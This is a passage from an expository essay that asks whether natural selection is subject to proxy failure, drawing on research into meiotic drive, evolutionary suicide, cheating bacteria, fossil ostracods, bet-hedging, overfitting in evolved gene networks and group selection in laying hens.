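A driving X chromosome causes the opposite problem, a shortage of males. Its male carriers have only daughters, which can make the population grow faster at first, until too few males remain to mate with the females. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, a 2025 study, notes that early models predicted extinction from this shortage of matings. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites laboratory colonies of *Drosophila* flies that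 natural drivers destroyed, and a wild population of *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State that crashed after a driving X left it with only females. The wild case is a single report, though, and many other wild populations carry sex-ratio drivers without collapsing.

### Why inheritance is still mostly fair

A driver harms most of the other genes in the same body, and those genes can evolve to stop it. In generation 12 of the example, mothers bear about nine sons for every daughter, so an average daughter has about nine times as many offspring as an average son. A gene on another chromosome that disabled the driver would give a father equal numbers of sons and daughters, and therefore about five times as many grandchildren as a father who has only sons. Such a *suppressor* would spread extremely fast, but it would have to exist already or arise very soon, because the population has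 only about five generations left.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* models this conflict and finds that suppression is the usual outcome, and that once a suppressor has evolved, the population generally loses the driver. The title borrows a phrase from the biologist Egbert Leigh, who compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority combines against any member whose acts hurt the rest. Crosses between populations or species support the idea that suppression is common. Some drivers show their effects only in hybrids, presumably because the hybrids inherit a driver without enough of the genes that normally suppress it.

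Whether the majority of genes can win also depends on which genes are inherited together. A driver that kills sperm usually needs at least two parts, one that kills and one that protects the sperm carrying the driver. Chromosomes normally exchange pieces during meiosis, which would soon separate the two parts, and the killing part would then destroy sperm that carry it. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* explains that selection strongly favours exact fairness among genes that mix freely, but that this reasoning fails where exchange is blocked. The *t*-haplotype keeps its parts together because they lie in stretches of chromosome that run in reverse order, which prevents exchange with the normal version. In many species, the X and Y also exchange little or nothing along most of their length, which makes sex chromosomes especially good places for drivers.

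Suppression isn't guaranteed. *Ancient gene drives* describes the *t*-haplotype and a driving X in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which may both be hundreds of thousands or even millions of years old. Neither shows any sign of being suppressed by the rest of the genome, but neither has taken over its species. Something else must be limiting them, perhaps the harm they do to their carriers. Partial suppression can also help. In the simulations in *Intragenomic conflict produces sex ratio dynamics that favor maternal sex ratio distorters*, suppressors usually didn't spread to the whole population, but moderate suppression still lowered the risk that a strong distorter would cause extinction.

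A driver may also survive because it is weak. Suppressors, costs to carriers and the advantage of producing the rarer sex can all keep sex-chromosome drivers from destroying their hosts. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* (2025) describes another possible limit, a driver whose own mechanism keeps it weak because cells divide unevenly during meiosis. This fits the idea that the drivers biologists can study today are those that did not spread well enough to destroy their hosts.

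Suppression is itself a result of natural selection, so selection can undo harm it has caused, but only as a side effect of suppressors leaving more copies of themselves. If a variant harms every individual equally, a gene that stopped the harm would gain no advantage over its rivals, and selection would not favour it.

### Evolving past the edge

A population can also die out from traits that have nothing to do with unfair inheritance. *Evolutionary suicide* occurs when selection drives a viable population to extinction. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, worked out when this can happen in mathematical models.

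One condition is that the population must collapse suddenly, while it is still fairly large. If numbers instead dwindled smoothly to zero as a trait approached some fatal value, the few animals left just short of that value would face hardly any competition. A mutant beyond the fatal value couldn't sustain itself even in an empty habitat, so it couldn't spread in a nearly empty one, and evolution would stop before reaching that value.

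Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example with a consumer and the resource it eats. Left alone, the resource settles at a density of 1. It breeds poorly when it is scarce, and below a density of 0.125 it cannot recover. Let *N* be the resource's density, *C* the consumers' density, and *s* the intensity with which a consumer harvests. In one version of the model, a consumer's growth rate is

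0.9*sN* − 0.1 − 6*C*

The first term is the food a consumer turns into offspring, the second is its ordinary death rate, and the third is the effect of competition with other consumers. All consumers face the same *N* and *C*, so the one that harvests hardest always does best, and *s* keeps rising.

At *s* = 3, the resource settles at a density of about 0.67 and the consumers at 0.29. At *s* = 4.28, the densities are 0.29 and 0.17. If *s* rises slightly more, the resource can no longer breed fast enough to replace what the consumers eat, and both species die out. Consumers with the intensity that causes the collapse have an advantage over their rivals at every moment before it.

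This is a *tragedy of the commons*, in which people or animals ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. One might think that suicide always requires such a conflict between the individual and the population. Parvinen and Dieckmann show that it doesn't, using a model in which a variant's advantage over another never depends on what the rest of the population is doing. If *x* is the size of the population this generation, in suitable units, then the next generation's size is

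*sx*²*e*^(−*x*)

where *s* is now the growth rate. The *x*² appears because animals find mates more easily when there are more of them, and the last factor represents crowding. A variant with a 10% higher *s* always leaves 10% more offspring than its rivals, so selection increases *s* steadily.

High growth rates produce booms followed by crashes. At *s* = 19, the largest boom takes the population to about 10.3, after which crowding cuts it to 0.069, just above the 0.056 it needs to recover. At *s* = 20, a boom can reach 10.8 and the crash that follows leaves 0.047. This is below the new minimum of 0.053, so the population will sooner or later die out. The threshold between survival and eventual extinction is at about *s* = 19.63.

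The example bears on whether selection has a goal. Selection in this model reliably maximises the growth rate, and the population dies as a result. So even when biologists can identify a quantity that selection always increases, they can't assume that the increase is good for the population.

Selection can also ruin a population without favouring greed. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) discuss a model by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams of prey that face a fixed number of predators. As the prey become scarcer, each one is more likely to be caught, so selection favours hiding more and feeding less. The cautious prey then have fewer young, which makes them scarcer still, and the process can continue until none are left.

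These models leave out many things that would stop the process in nature. Most obviously, harvesting harder or growing faster usually has drawbacks for the individual. If each increase in harvesting effort also raised a consumer's chance of dying, *s* might settle at a safe value. Parvinen and Dieckmann list other things that can prevent evolutionary suicide, including living among relatives, moving to less damaged places, and evolution in another trait or another sex. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* adds cannibalism to the list, and notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that it may nonetheless be fairly common. The fossil record contains a huge number of extinct species, and it is hard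 to tell which of them selection helped to destroy.

### Cheating bacteria

Bacteria make a good test because an experimenter can watch many generations and count the survivors. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become spores that can survive starvation, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. This process requires the cells to exchange chemical signals. Some mutants don't make the signals and produce few or no spores on their own, but when mixed with normal cells, they use their neighbours' signals and form proportionally more spores than the neighbours do. Biologists call these mutants cheaters and the normal cells cooperators.

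Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put such mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and growth. According to *MyxoEE-2*, the research group's description of the experiment, there were three genetically different cheaters, each starting at 1% of a population that was otherwise all cooperators. In each of the five cycles, the bacteria grew in a nutrient-rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates, where only spores would carry the population into the next cycle.

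The outcome depended on the cheater. Some cheaters persisted alongside the cooperators, either with little effect on the total number of cells or after a severe crash. Others became so common that spore production collapsed and they died out, leaving a few cooperators to rebuild the population. In the worst cases, both cheaters and cooperators died out. A cheater's share of the spores predicted its spread very well but did not predict the total number of spores.

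These extinctions are a real counterpart to the imagined grazing animals that outbred their rivals and then starved. They would be failures of selection if its goal were persistence, but the cheaters' spread from 1% is also evidence that persistence isn't its goal. The experiment establishes more firmly that organisms can succeed in selection even as their population dies out, and that this happens in living organisms as well as in equations.

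The researchers had not planned for new mutations to matter, but in one of the populations a cheater mutated into a new cooperator, which they named Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating ancestor could not exploit it. The researchers traced the change to a mutation affecting a small RNA molecule that helps control when the bacteria form spores. So selection can repair the damage if the right mutation arises before the population dies out, but there is no guarantee that one will.

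*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, published in December 2024, reports that cheaters have repeatedly spread quickly through laboratory populations of *Myxococcus* and sometimes caused extinction. The 2003 result therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to three strains.

### When cheaters do not cause collapse

Whether cheating is fatal depends mostly on whether cooperators keep any of the benefit they produce. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, analysed microbes in a chemostat, a vessel where fresh nutrient flows in at the same rate as the culture flows out. The microbes can't use the nutrient until an enzyme has digested it. Cooperators put some of their food into making the enzyme, while cheaters put all of theirs into growth.

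In one of Schuster and colleagues' examples, cooperators use 80% of their food for growth and 20% for the enzyme. If a cheater grows at rate *F*, a cooperator grows at 0.8*F*, and the outflow removes both at the same rate, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls whenever there is anything to eat. Eventually too few cooperators remain to make enough enzyme, growth drops below the outflow, and the outflow removes the whole population. The researchers proved that this happens whenever any cheaters are present at the start. Cooperators alone can last indefinitely if they start with enough enzyme or digested food.

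The proof assumes that the liquid is well mixed and that all cells have equal access to the digested nutrient. Yeast growing on sucrose violates the second assumption. Its cooperators release an enzyme that splits the sugar, and they capture a small part of the product before it drifts away. When cooperators are rare, this share gives them an advantage over cheaters. *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations* found that cheaters could invade a population of this yeast without destroying it. Cooperators became a small fraction of the cells, but the total density settled less than 10% below that of a population without cheaters.

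The yeast did become more fragile, and cell counts alone would not have shown most of the harm. With fewer cooperators, a smaller shock, such as a sudden dilution, could shrink the population too far for it to recover.

Dividing a population into groups can also protect it. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil decomposition* finds that in a single isolated patch of soil with many microbes, selection always reduces investment in a shared enzyme until the population dies. In smaller populations, chance can interrupt this decline, because a microbe that invests less may fail to establish itself. If there are many patches, selection can also act among them.

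In the simplest form of *group selection*, groups with more cooperators outgrow groups with more cheaters. Suppose one patch has 20% cheaters and another of equal size has 80%. The first produces 1,000 cells for the next generation, of which 30% are cheaters. The second produces only 100, of which 90% are cheaters. Cheaters have become more common in both patches, but their overall share has fallen from 50% to about 35% because the first patch produced ten times as many cells.

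If the patches stay as they are, cheaters keep becoming more common in each one and the effect doesn't last. For it to last, the cells have to disperse and form new groups that again differ in how many cheaters they contain. Groups of close relatives meet this condition especially well. In wild social amoebae, which also form spores together, relatives group together so much that destructive cheaters have little chance to spread.

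### Male investment in fossil ostracods

Experiments on microbes cover weeks, but biologists need a much longer record to find out whether success within a species can shorten the life of the species itself. Fossils of ostracods, tiny crustaceans with two hinged shells, provide one. In one large group of ostracods, males have longer shells than females of the same species because a male's shell has to hold a large muscular pump for sperm. Palaeontologists can therefore tell the sexes apart in fossils, which is rarely possible in other animals.

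In theory, competition among males could help a species by weeding out males with harmful mutations and speeding up adaptation. It could also hurt the species by diverting resources from survival, harming females, or reducing the number of males that breed. Experiments had produced mixed results. Studies of living species couldn't observe extinction, so they had to rely on signs of risk, such as a falling population.

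In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018) studied 93 ostracod species that lived between about 84 and 66 million years ago in what is now the southern United States. They recorded the layers of rock in which each species appeared in Mississippi, and measured how far males and females differed in size and shape. They then compared 576 statistical models of how species arose, disappeared and left fossils. The method, which comes from studies where researchers mark living animals and later try to catch them again, allows for the possibility that a species was alive but left no fossils in a particular layer.

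Species with the greatest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years and an expected lifespan of 1.6 million years, compared with 0.06 and 15.5 million years for those with the least. If the risk stays constant, a species with the greatest male investment has about a 4% chance of lasting five million years, while one with the least has about a 72% chance. Models in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3% of the statistical support. A wide geographic range also protected species, but range and family membership couldn't explain the pattern on their own. Results from a set of rocks in Alabama were similar.

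This is strong evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that selection for male investment drove any particular species extinct. The shells are an indirect measure of what males spent on reproduction, and some unmeasured feature of the high-investment species might have made them vulnerable. Selection also may not have caused the extinctions on its own. Heavy investment may have been harmless until the climate or the sea changed, and then left the species with too few spare resources to cope.

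A later study, *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020), compared ostracods from before and after the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs. Species with very high male investment became much less common, as expected, but so did those with very low investment. Most of the shift away from high investment came from evolution within surviving genera, so the loss of whole genera explains only part of it.

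### Selection among lineages

If harmful traits shorten the life of a species, selection can also act among species. A *lineage* is a line of descent, such as a species and the species that branch off from it. Lineages that avoid harmful traits last longer and have more time to branch, so over millions of years they may outnumber the others. This *lineage selection* is the main reply to the view that evolutionary suicide shows selection out of control, because selection at this higher level removes lineages with harmful traits.

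Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007) tested the idea with a model in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*. Animals in each species could spend effort on selfish competition, such as fights over nesting sites. This competition won them a larger share of resources but lowered the species' reproduction. Species differed in their "incentive to be selfish", meaning how much an individual could gain from such competition.

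In one version with two species, selection among individuals favoured putting about 9% of effort into fighting. This cost a species living alone only a few of its members. But when a similar species that didn't fight lived in the same place, the fighters died out before they evolved to that level. A trait that is far from fatal by itself can therefore wipe out a species by making it only slightly worse than a competitor.

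The researchers then simulated many species that could evolve, split and die out. In one set of runs, the median incentive to be selfish among surviving species fell from 3.46 to 1.65 without competition between species, and to 0.63 with it. Rankin and colleagues concluded that such extinctions could explain why living species are less selfish than we would expect from individual selection alone. They acknowledged a rival explanation, that the incentive to be selfish is rarely high enough to cause extinctions at all. Both explanations predict that surviving species will be fairly restrained, so we can't tell which is right by observing restraint in living species.

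In this model, individual selection still shaped behavior within each species, so animals evolved to be as selfish as was advantageous in their circumstances. Lineage selection changed which species remained, and therefore how often selfishness was advantageous. This resembles a market in which reckless firms go bankrupt but no manager becomes more careful. It is a weaker form of control than the proxy cascade suggests, because higher-level selection can destroy a lower-level system without first improving it.

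How well lineage selection keeps a harmful trait rare depends on how often species acquire the trait. Suppose restrained species and species with heavy male investment branch at the same rate and have the extinction rates from the two ends of the ostracod study. The investing species' extinction rate is then higher by 0.58 per million years. If restrained species evolve heavy investment at a rate of *u* per million years and never evolve back, the investing species' share of all species settles at *u*/0.58. That share is about 17% if *u* is 0.1 and 52% if *u* is 0.3. If *u* reaches 0.58, every species ends up with the trait. Even a tenfold difference in extinction risk may therefore not keep a harmful trait rare, though these numbers are only an illustration.

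A plant that fertilises its own seeds can pass on more copies of its genes, because it contributes both the egg and the pollen and can still send pollen to other plants. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists self-fertilisation, asexual reproduction in animals and large body size in mammals as traits that selection may favour among individuals even though they make extinction more likely. Rankin and colleagues also mention that extinction risk is associated with strong sperm competition in birds and with large genomes, which often contain a lot of selfish DNA. If these links are causal, selection within lineages keeps producing lineages with these traits, and selection between lineages removes them.

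Selection among lineages is weaker than selection among organisms, partly because there are far fewer species than organisms and species take much longer to reproduce. In the Hamilton example, a driver spread from one male to the whole population in under 20 generations, which for a fly might be a year or two. Lineage selection can respond only after the species is gone, by favouring relatives that never had the driver. It also depends on differences among those relatives, because if every species in a group has the same weakness, their extinctions leave no better lineage to spread.

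### Is any level the top one?

Evidence from drivers, bacteria and fossils makes it hard to treat natural selection as a single regulator above all living creatures, as John and colleagues do. Selection among the genes in a body can oppose selection among bodies, which can oppose selection among groups or species. All of these processes are natural selection, so the claim that selection has no regulator above it is true of most of them only if one ignores the next level up.

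A larger unit also doesn't necessarily have more influence. A driver with *k* = 0.9 reached 80% against strong selection among organisms, whereas the parliament of genes can usually stop a driver without any help from selection among species. The influence of each level depends on how much its units differ, how reliably they pass on the difference, and how quickly they replace one another. Genes and organisms are usually replaced much faster than species are.

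Higher-level selection doesn't always oppose proxy failure at a lower level. John and colleagues note that a higher-level system can sometimes make use of it. Sex-ratio distortion may be an example. Females usually limit how fast a population can grow, so a distorter that moderately increases the proportion of daughters can raise the productivity of the whole population. Although the distorter makes inheritance unfair, it could help one population outgrow another. In the simulations of conflict within the genome, a suppressor that spread through the whole population also removed the gain in productivity.

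The top level could be defined as selection among the largest units that still compete, such as species or whole branches of the tree of life, since no other selection process would regulate it. Selection at this level would be slow, have few units to act on, and exert little control over most of what happens inside them. It would also be no more likely to have a goal than selection at lower levels. Lasting lineages are more common later because they survived, which is no better evidence that selection aims to preserve life than the spread of cheaters is that it aims to destroy it.

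Selection also cannot act at ever higher levels. It requires several units that vary and pass on their differences, and as far as anyone knows, life on Earth as a whole is the only unit of its kind. If evolution produced something that destroyed all of it, selection would have no surviving rival to favour.

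## Does selection mistake past success for future success?

Greedy consumers and cheating bacteria destroy what they live on. But a population can also be harmed by changes in its surroundings that it did not cause. A variant is common today because its ancestors reproduced well, possibly under conditions that will not return. One could therefore treat reproduction now as natural selection's proxy for survival later. That would supply the proxy missing from the scheme of John and colleagues, where selection had a possible goal but no obvious proxy.

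### A run of good years

Suppose an annual plant comes in two types that breed true. Type A multiplies its numbers by 3 in a good year and by 0.3 in a bad one, while type B multiplies by 1.1 every year. The two start in equal numbers, and five good years follow. A multiplies by 243 over those years and B by about 1.6, which leaves B with less than 1% of the population. If the site has room for only 100 plants, B has probably disappeared.

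From then on, good and bad years alternate. Every two years, A multiplies by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, shrinking by 10%, while B grows by 21%. If a few B plants are left, the ratio of B to A rises by about 34% every two years, and B catches up after 34 years. If none are left, 100 A plants will dwindle to one in a little under 90 years.

The ordinary average of the yearly multipliers does not show this. If good and bad years are equally common, the average is 1.65 for A and 1.1 for B. But each year's growth multiplies the last year's result, so long-run growth depends on the *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* years' multipliers. A's geometric mean is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, and B's is 1.1. A single terrible year lowers the geometric mean a great deal, and a year with no survivors reduces it to zero however good the other years were. With these multipliers,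 A outgrows B in the long run only if more than about 56% of years are good.

Now add a type C, which gives half of its offspring A's way of life and half B's, whatever the weather.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 2.05 | 0.7 | 1.375 | 1.2 |

C has a lower average than A but a higher geometric mean than A or B. Its share of the population also falls less than B's during the lucky run at the start. If C and A begin in equal numbers, C still makes up 13% of the population after five good years.

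Selection can favour a strategy with lower mean fitness than its rival because the strategy's fitness varies less. Biologists call this *bet-hedging* (Overton and Sharkey 2021, *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*). The classic example is a desert annual that keeps some of its seeds dormant in the soil even when conditions are favourable. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* explains that a plant gains most in the short term if all its seeds germinate, but a drought could then wipe out its whole line. In 1966 D. Cohen modelled how large the germinating fraction should be, given the chance of a good year. Field studies have supported the prediction that this fraction should rise with rainfall, according to Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*.

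So natural selection can favour a strategy that does worse in most years, without any foresight. Past droughts killed the lines that kept no seeds in reserve, and the survivors' descendants inherited the tendency to keep some. Reproduction over hundreds of varied seasons is a much better guide to long-term survival than reproduction in a single season.

### When the bad year comes too seldom

The hedge can evolve only if bad years arrive before the hedgers have disappeared. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* (2007) works out roughly how often that has to be. Let *N* be the size of the population, *s* the hedgers' advantage when the rare environment occurs, and *θ* the rate at which it occurs, taken here as a rate per generation. For selection to favour bet-hedging by a ratio of at least *R*, the model requires

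*sN* > log *R* and *θN* > √*R*

With *R* = 100 and a population of 1,000, the advantage must exceed about 0.5% and the rare environment must occur more than once every 100 generations. In a population of a million, it is enough for the rare environment to occur once every 100,000 generations. A small population may therefore have no defence against a disaster that a large one has evolved to survive, even if both have faced it equally often.

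Chance can also reverse the direction of selection. In *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024) found in simulations that the same hedge could be harmful in a small population and beneficial in a larger one. They saw this with realistic figures for a poppy whose seeds germinate at varying times and a *Salmonella* bacterium that can persist through antibiotic treatment.

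Okabe and colleagues raise a different problem: the best strategy can depend on how far ahead one looks. They simulated populations of 100 individuals in which two kinds of year were equally likely. A steady strategy multiplied the population by 0.8 or 0.79, depending on the year, and a variable one multiplied it by 0.6 or 1. Both strategies led to decline, but the steady one had the higher geometric mean, at about 0.795 against 0.775. For the first 30 generations, populations with the steady strategy were more likely to survive. After 40 generations, populations with the variable strategy were more likely to survive, presumably because a lucky run of years could keep a few of them going. Nearly all the populations had died out by then, so the difference was tiny, and the researchers needed a million runs to detect it.

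A strategy can be more likely than an alternative to survive for 20 generations but less likely to survive for 50. Anyone who calls present reproduction a bad proxy for future survival therefore has to specify how far in the future they mean, and natural selection doesn't set a particular time.

### Evolution as learning

A student who memorises the answers to last year's exam may do badly on this year's. Similarly, a machine learning model *overfits* when it matches its training examples so closely that it learns their accidental features along with the general pattern, and then does worse on new examples. One can think of the environments a population has lived through as its training examples. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that this is more than a superficial analogy, because selection changes the interactions among genes by the same principles by which simple learning networks change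 their connections.

John and colleagues apply a related idea to proxies in general. An organism's proxies reflect the finite set of environments in which its ancestors evolved, but the number of possible future environments is unlimited, so even random change should tend to separate a proxy from its goal. This is true to a point, but the same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn from experience. Learning works when new cases share a structure with old ones, so whether a proxy keeps tracking its goal depends largely on whether future environments resemble past ones in this way.

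Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this with simulated logic circuits. Each circuit had four inputs and one output, and its fitness was the share of input combinations for which it gave the right answer. One goal was to output "true" if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. Some populations evolved under a single fixed goal. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations over 100,000 generations, but each new goal reused the same parts. For example, the new goal might be to output "true" if the first two inputs matched or the last two differed.

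After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals often needed only one generation, and one or two mutations, to readapt to a goal they had faced before. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a similar change.

The more telling test used goals that neither kind of population had encountered. Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of circuits from each kind and tracked whose descendants took over. The circuits with a varied history won about 75% of the time when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and about 70% when one part was entirely new. When the goal was a random function with no such parts, each side won equally often. In simulations of RNA molecules evolved to fold into target shapes, those with a varied history also did better on new combinations of familiar parts but showed no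 clear advantage when a part was new.

This is a measure of *evolvability*, the capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Here the useful variation was specific to one family of goals. When Parter and colleagues held the goal constant and gave smaller circuits a slight advantage, evolvability fell sharply within a few tens of generations. The flexible circuits usually contained more gates than the current goal required, so selection for smaller circuits removed gates that would have been useful later.

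### Overfitting to three insects

*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) tested directly for overfitting. The researchers simulated networks of genes that developed into insect-like patterns, with or without features such as antennae and wings. Eight patterns were built from the same parts, but the networks evolved toward only three of them, with the target switching every 20,000 generations. The researchers then started the evolved networks from random gene activity and recorded which patterns they produced.

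At first the networks became better at producing both the three past targets and the family as a whole. Later, their match to the past targets kept improving while their match to the whole family got worse. This is what machine-learning researchers call overfitting: the networks increasingly repeated what had worked before and seldom produced the other members of the family.

The results depended on how often the target switched, but no rate solved the problem. When the target switched every two generations, the networks settled on a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, they learned only the first target. At intermediate rates, they reproduced all three and could also produce three more members of the family, though not often.

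Two other conditions helped, and both have counterparts in machine learning. Random noise in the targets delayed the overfitting but didn't prevent it. A fitness penalty on connections between genes worked better. When the penalty fell mainly on strong connections, the networks stopped getting worse at the wider family. When it favoured having few connections, they learned to produce all eight patterns after evolving under only three. The networks learned nothing if the penalty was too high.

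Pressure to economize therefore preserved flexibility here, although it had destroyed flexibility in the logic circuits. This is probably because these targets kept changing, while Parter and colleagues held the goal constant when they measured the loss. Spare parts are wasteful when the goal stays constant, but when targets change, a connection that suits only one of them is better to remove than one that suits them all.

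An engineer can add such a penalty when training a neural network because it will help with new data. In the simulations of Kouvaris and colleagues, selection depended only on immediate fitness, which included a penalty for connections. Any benefit in future environments was a side effect. A natural population will have this protection only if connections happen to reduce fitness by roughly the right amount.

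In both sets of simulations, the researchers also ensured that past and future would share a structure by building every environment in the family from the same parts. Parter and colleagues make a reasonable case that natural environments often share parts too. Animals must find food, avoid predators and reproduce wherever they live, although the details vary. But the simulations cannot show how often real environmental changes recombine old parts and how often they are more like the random function.

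### Mutation rates that stop improvement

Evolvability also depends on how often mutations occur. Most mutations with any effect are harmful, so a low rate is good for an organism's immediate offspring, but a population cannot improve without mutations. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues measured this conflict in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

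They first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations. The populations that ended up fittest had about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. In the first 50 generations, though, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness.

The researchers then allowed the rate itself to evolve. Whether it started high or low, it always ended up far below the best rate of 4.6, and populations that started at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. On a logarithmic scale, final fitness averaged 14.5 in populations held at the best rate, but only 4.6 in those whose rates evolved from a high start and 1.2 in those whose rates evolved from a low start.

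To find out why, Clune and colleagues made organisms with the best long-term mutation rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 runs, even though they could not improve further. The researchers described selection as "shortsighted".

The result depends on how hard improvements are to reach. In a simpler version of the experiment, where each step towards a better genome was itself an improvement, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When an organism had to pass through several harmful changes first, the rates fell far below that value. A lineage with a high mutation rate suffers more harmful mutations in every generation, and if the improvement takes too long to appear, rivals replace the lineage first.

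### Organisms that fit an earlier world

A trait that used to help can become harmful when the environment changes. Biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*. John and colleagues give the example of a tendency to put on weight easily, which helps when food may run short but becomes harmful if food is always available.

Researchers measured a delay in adaptation among the salmon of the river Eira, whose average mass took about six generations to catch up with a change in the river's flow. The salmon had inherited growth patterns that suited the old flow, and those whose patterns happened to suit the new flow better left more young. The mismatch involved no deceptive signal, and selection ended it.

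Other mismatches do involve a faulty cue. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, another commentary on the article by John and colleagues, points out that selection is too slow to guide behaviour from day to day. Animals act instead on rewards that selection shaped in earlier conditions. In addiction, though, the proxy that fails is the brain's, not selection's. If heavy drinking reduces the number of children people have, selection will favour those who are less drawn to alcohol. Ainslie mentions that a gene that makes alcohol less attractive has become established in some human populations.

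Mismatch is therefore weak evidence against the claim that natural selection is exempt from proxy failure. The problem comes from the organism's cue, if it uses one, or from the time a population needs to change.

### Open failure, closed failure or none

The example of the two plants looks like open proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor from the start. Type A left more offspring without corrupting the count, and the weather then changed for reasons unrelated to the plants.

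That verdict does not apply to the mutation rates, because optimising the proxy made it worse. Digital organisms that stopped mutating raised their immediate success in a way that did not contribute to long-term improvement, and as they spread, the population lost its ability to improve. Similarly, the gene networks' fit to the wider family of environments got worse because selection kept improving their fit to past ones. If future success is the goal, selection suffered a closed failure in both cases.

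Future success is a poor candidate for selection's goal. If selection aimed at long-term adaptation, the mutation rate should have evolved toward about 4.6, but the populations moved away from that rate even when they started close to it. Bet-hedging can also be explained without a long-term goal, though it looks like better evidence for one. Desert plants with dormant seeds give up offspring in good years and survive droughts as a result, but one can predict this dormancy by following births and deaths from year to year and multiplying the results.

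It is also hard to say where the mistake would be, because mistaking past success for future success requires a forecast. A plant that germinates at the first rain could be said to rely on a forecast, in the teleonomic sense that its ancestors did well when rain at that time was followed by more. Selection among the plants involves no forecast, because which plants survive each year depends on that year's weather.

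A defender of the exemption can add that selection keeps updating. An exam written ten years ago may test the wrong things today, but births and deaths always reflect present conditions. When bad years become more common, type B begins to gain on type A at once, without anyone having to revise a standard. The Eira salmon show that this can work within a few generations. This is a good answer to the charge that selection relies on old information.

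But as with the cheating bacteria, recovery depends on the right variant being available. If no B plants survived the five good years, selection cannot favour them when bad weather returns. Past selection can also make a mutation that would rescue the population less likely to arise in time. Clune and colleagues found that falling mutation rates reinforce themselves when improvements are hard to reach, because a lower rate means a longer wait for the next useful mutation, which gives an even lower rate more time to take over.

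## What happens when selection is given a goal from outside?

So far, anyone claiming that selection had failed first had to choose a goal for it. Farmers and programmers who use selection already have goals, such as more eggs or a better algorithm, so they can usually tell when selection fails to meet them. Their failures help separate two possible reasons why natural selection is exempt from proxy failure: it is at the top of the hierarchy, and nobody gives it a goal.

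### Breeding hens that share a cage

In *artificial selection*, people decide which individuals reproduce. A farmer who wants more eggs might count each hen's eggs and breed from the best layers. This works well if a hen's count depends only on her own ability to lay, but hens that live together affect one another's laying. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, pecking and cannibalising the others. Breeding from them can therefore lower total egg production.

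Suppose that nine hens share a cage, and that each lays 200 eggs a year if all are peaceful. An aggressive hen lays 20 more but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 5 fewer. In a mixed cage, an aggressive hen lays 25 more than a peaceful one, because she gains 20 and doesn't lose the 5 eggs that her own aggression takes from each of the others. A farmer who breeds from the best individual layers will end up with cages full of aggressive hens, each laying only 180 eggs (200 + 20 − 40). Breeding from the best whole cages instead would favor peaceful hens, because each aggressive hen lowers her cage's total by 20.

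*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorns and compared whole cages. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the drop by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year.

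A hen's egg total is roughly the number of days she survives multiplied by her daily rate of laying. Average survival doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the rate rose by about 30%, from 0.52 to 0.68 eggs a day, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

Muir compared these birds with an unselected line kept in single cages, which had a mortality of 9.1% in the sixth generation. By then, the selected hens were apparently no more likely to die in shared cages than unselected hens were alone. But this comparison doesn't show what would have happened to a line bred from the best individual layers. Other experiments come closer to testing that. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes flour beetle experiments in which selecting whole groups changed population size and selecting individuals did not. Leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis* showed the same pattern.

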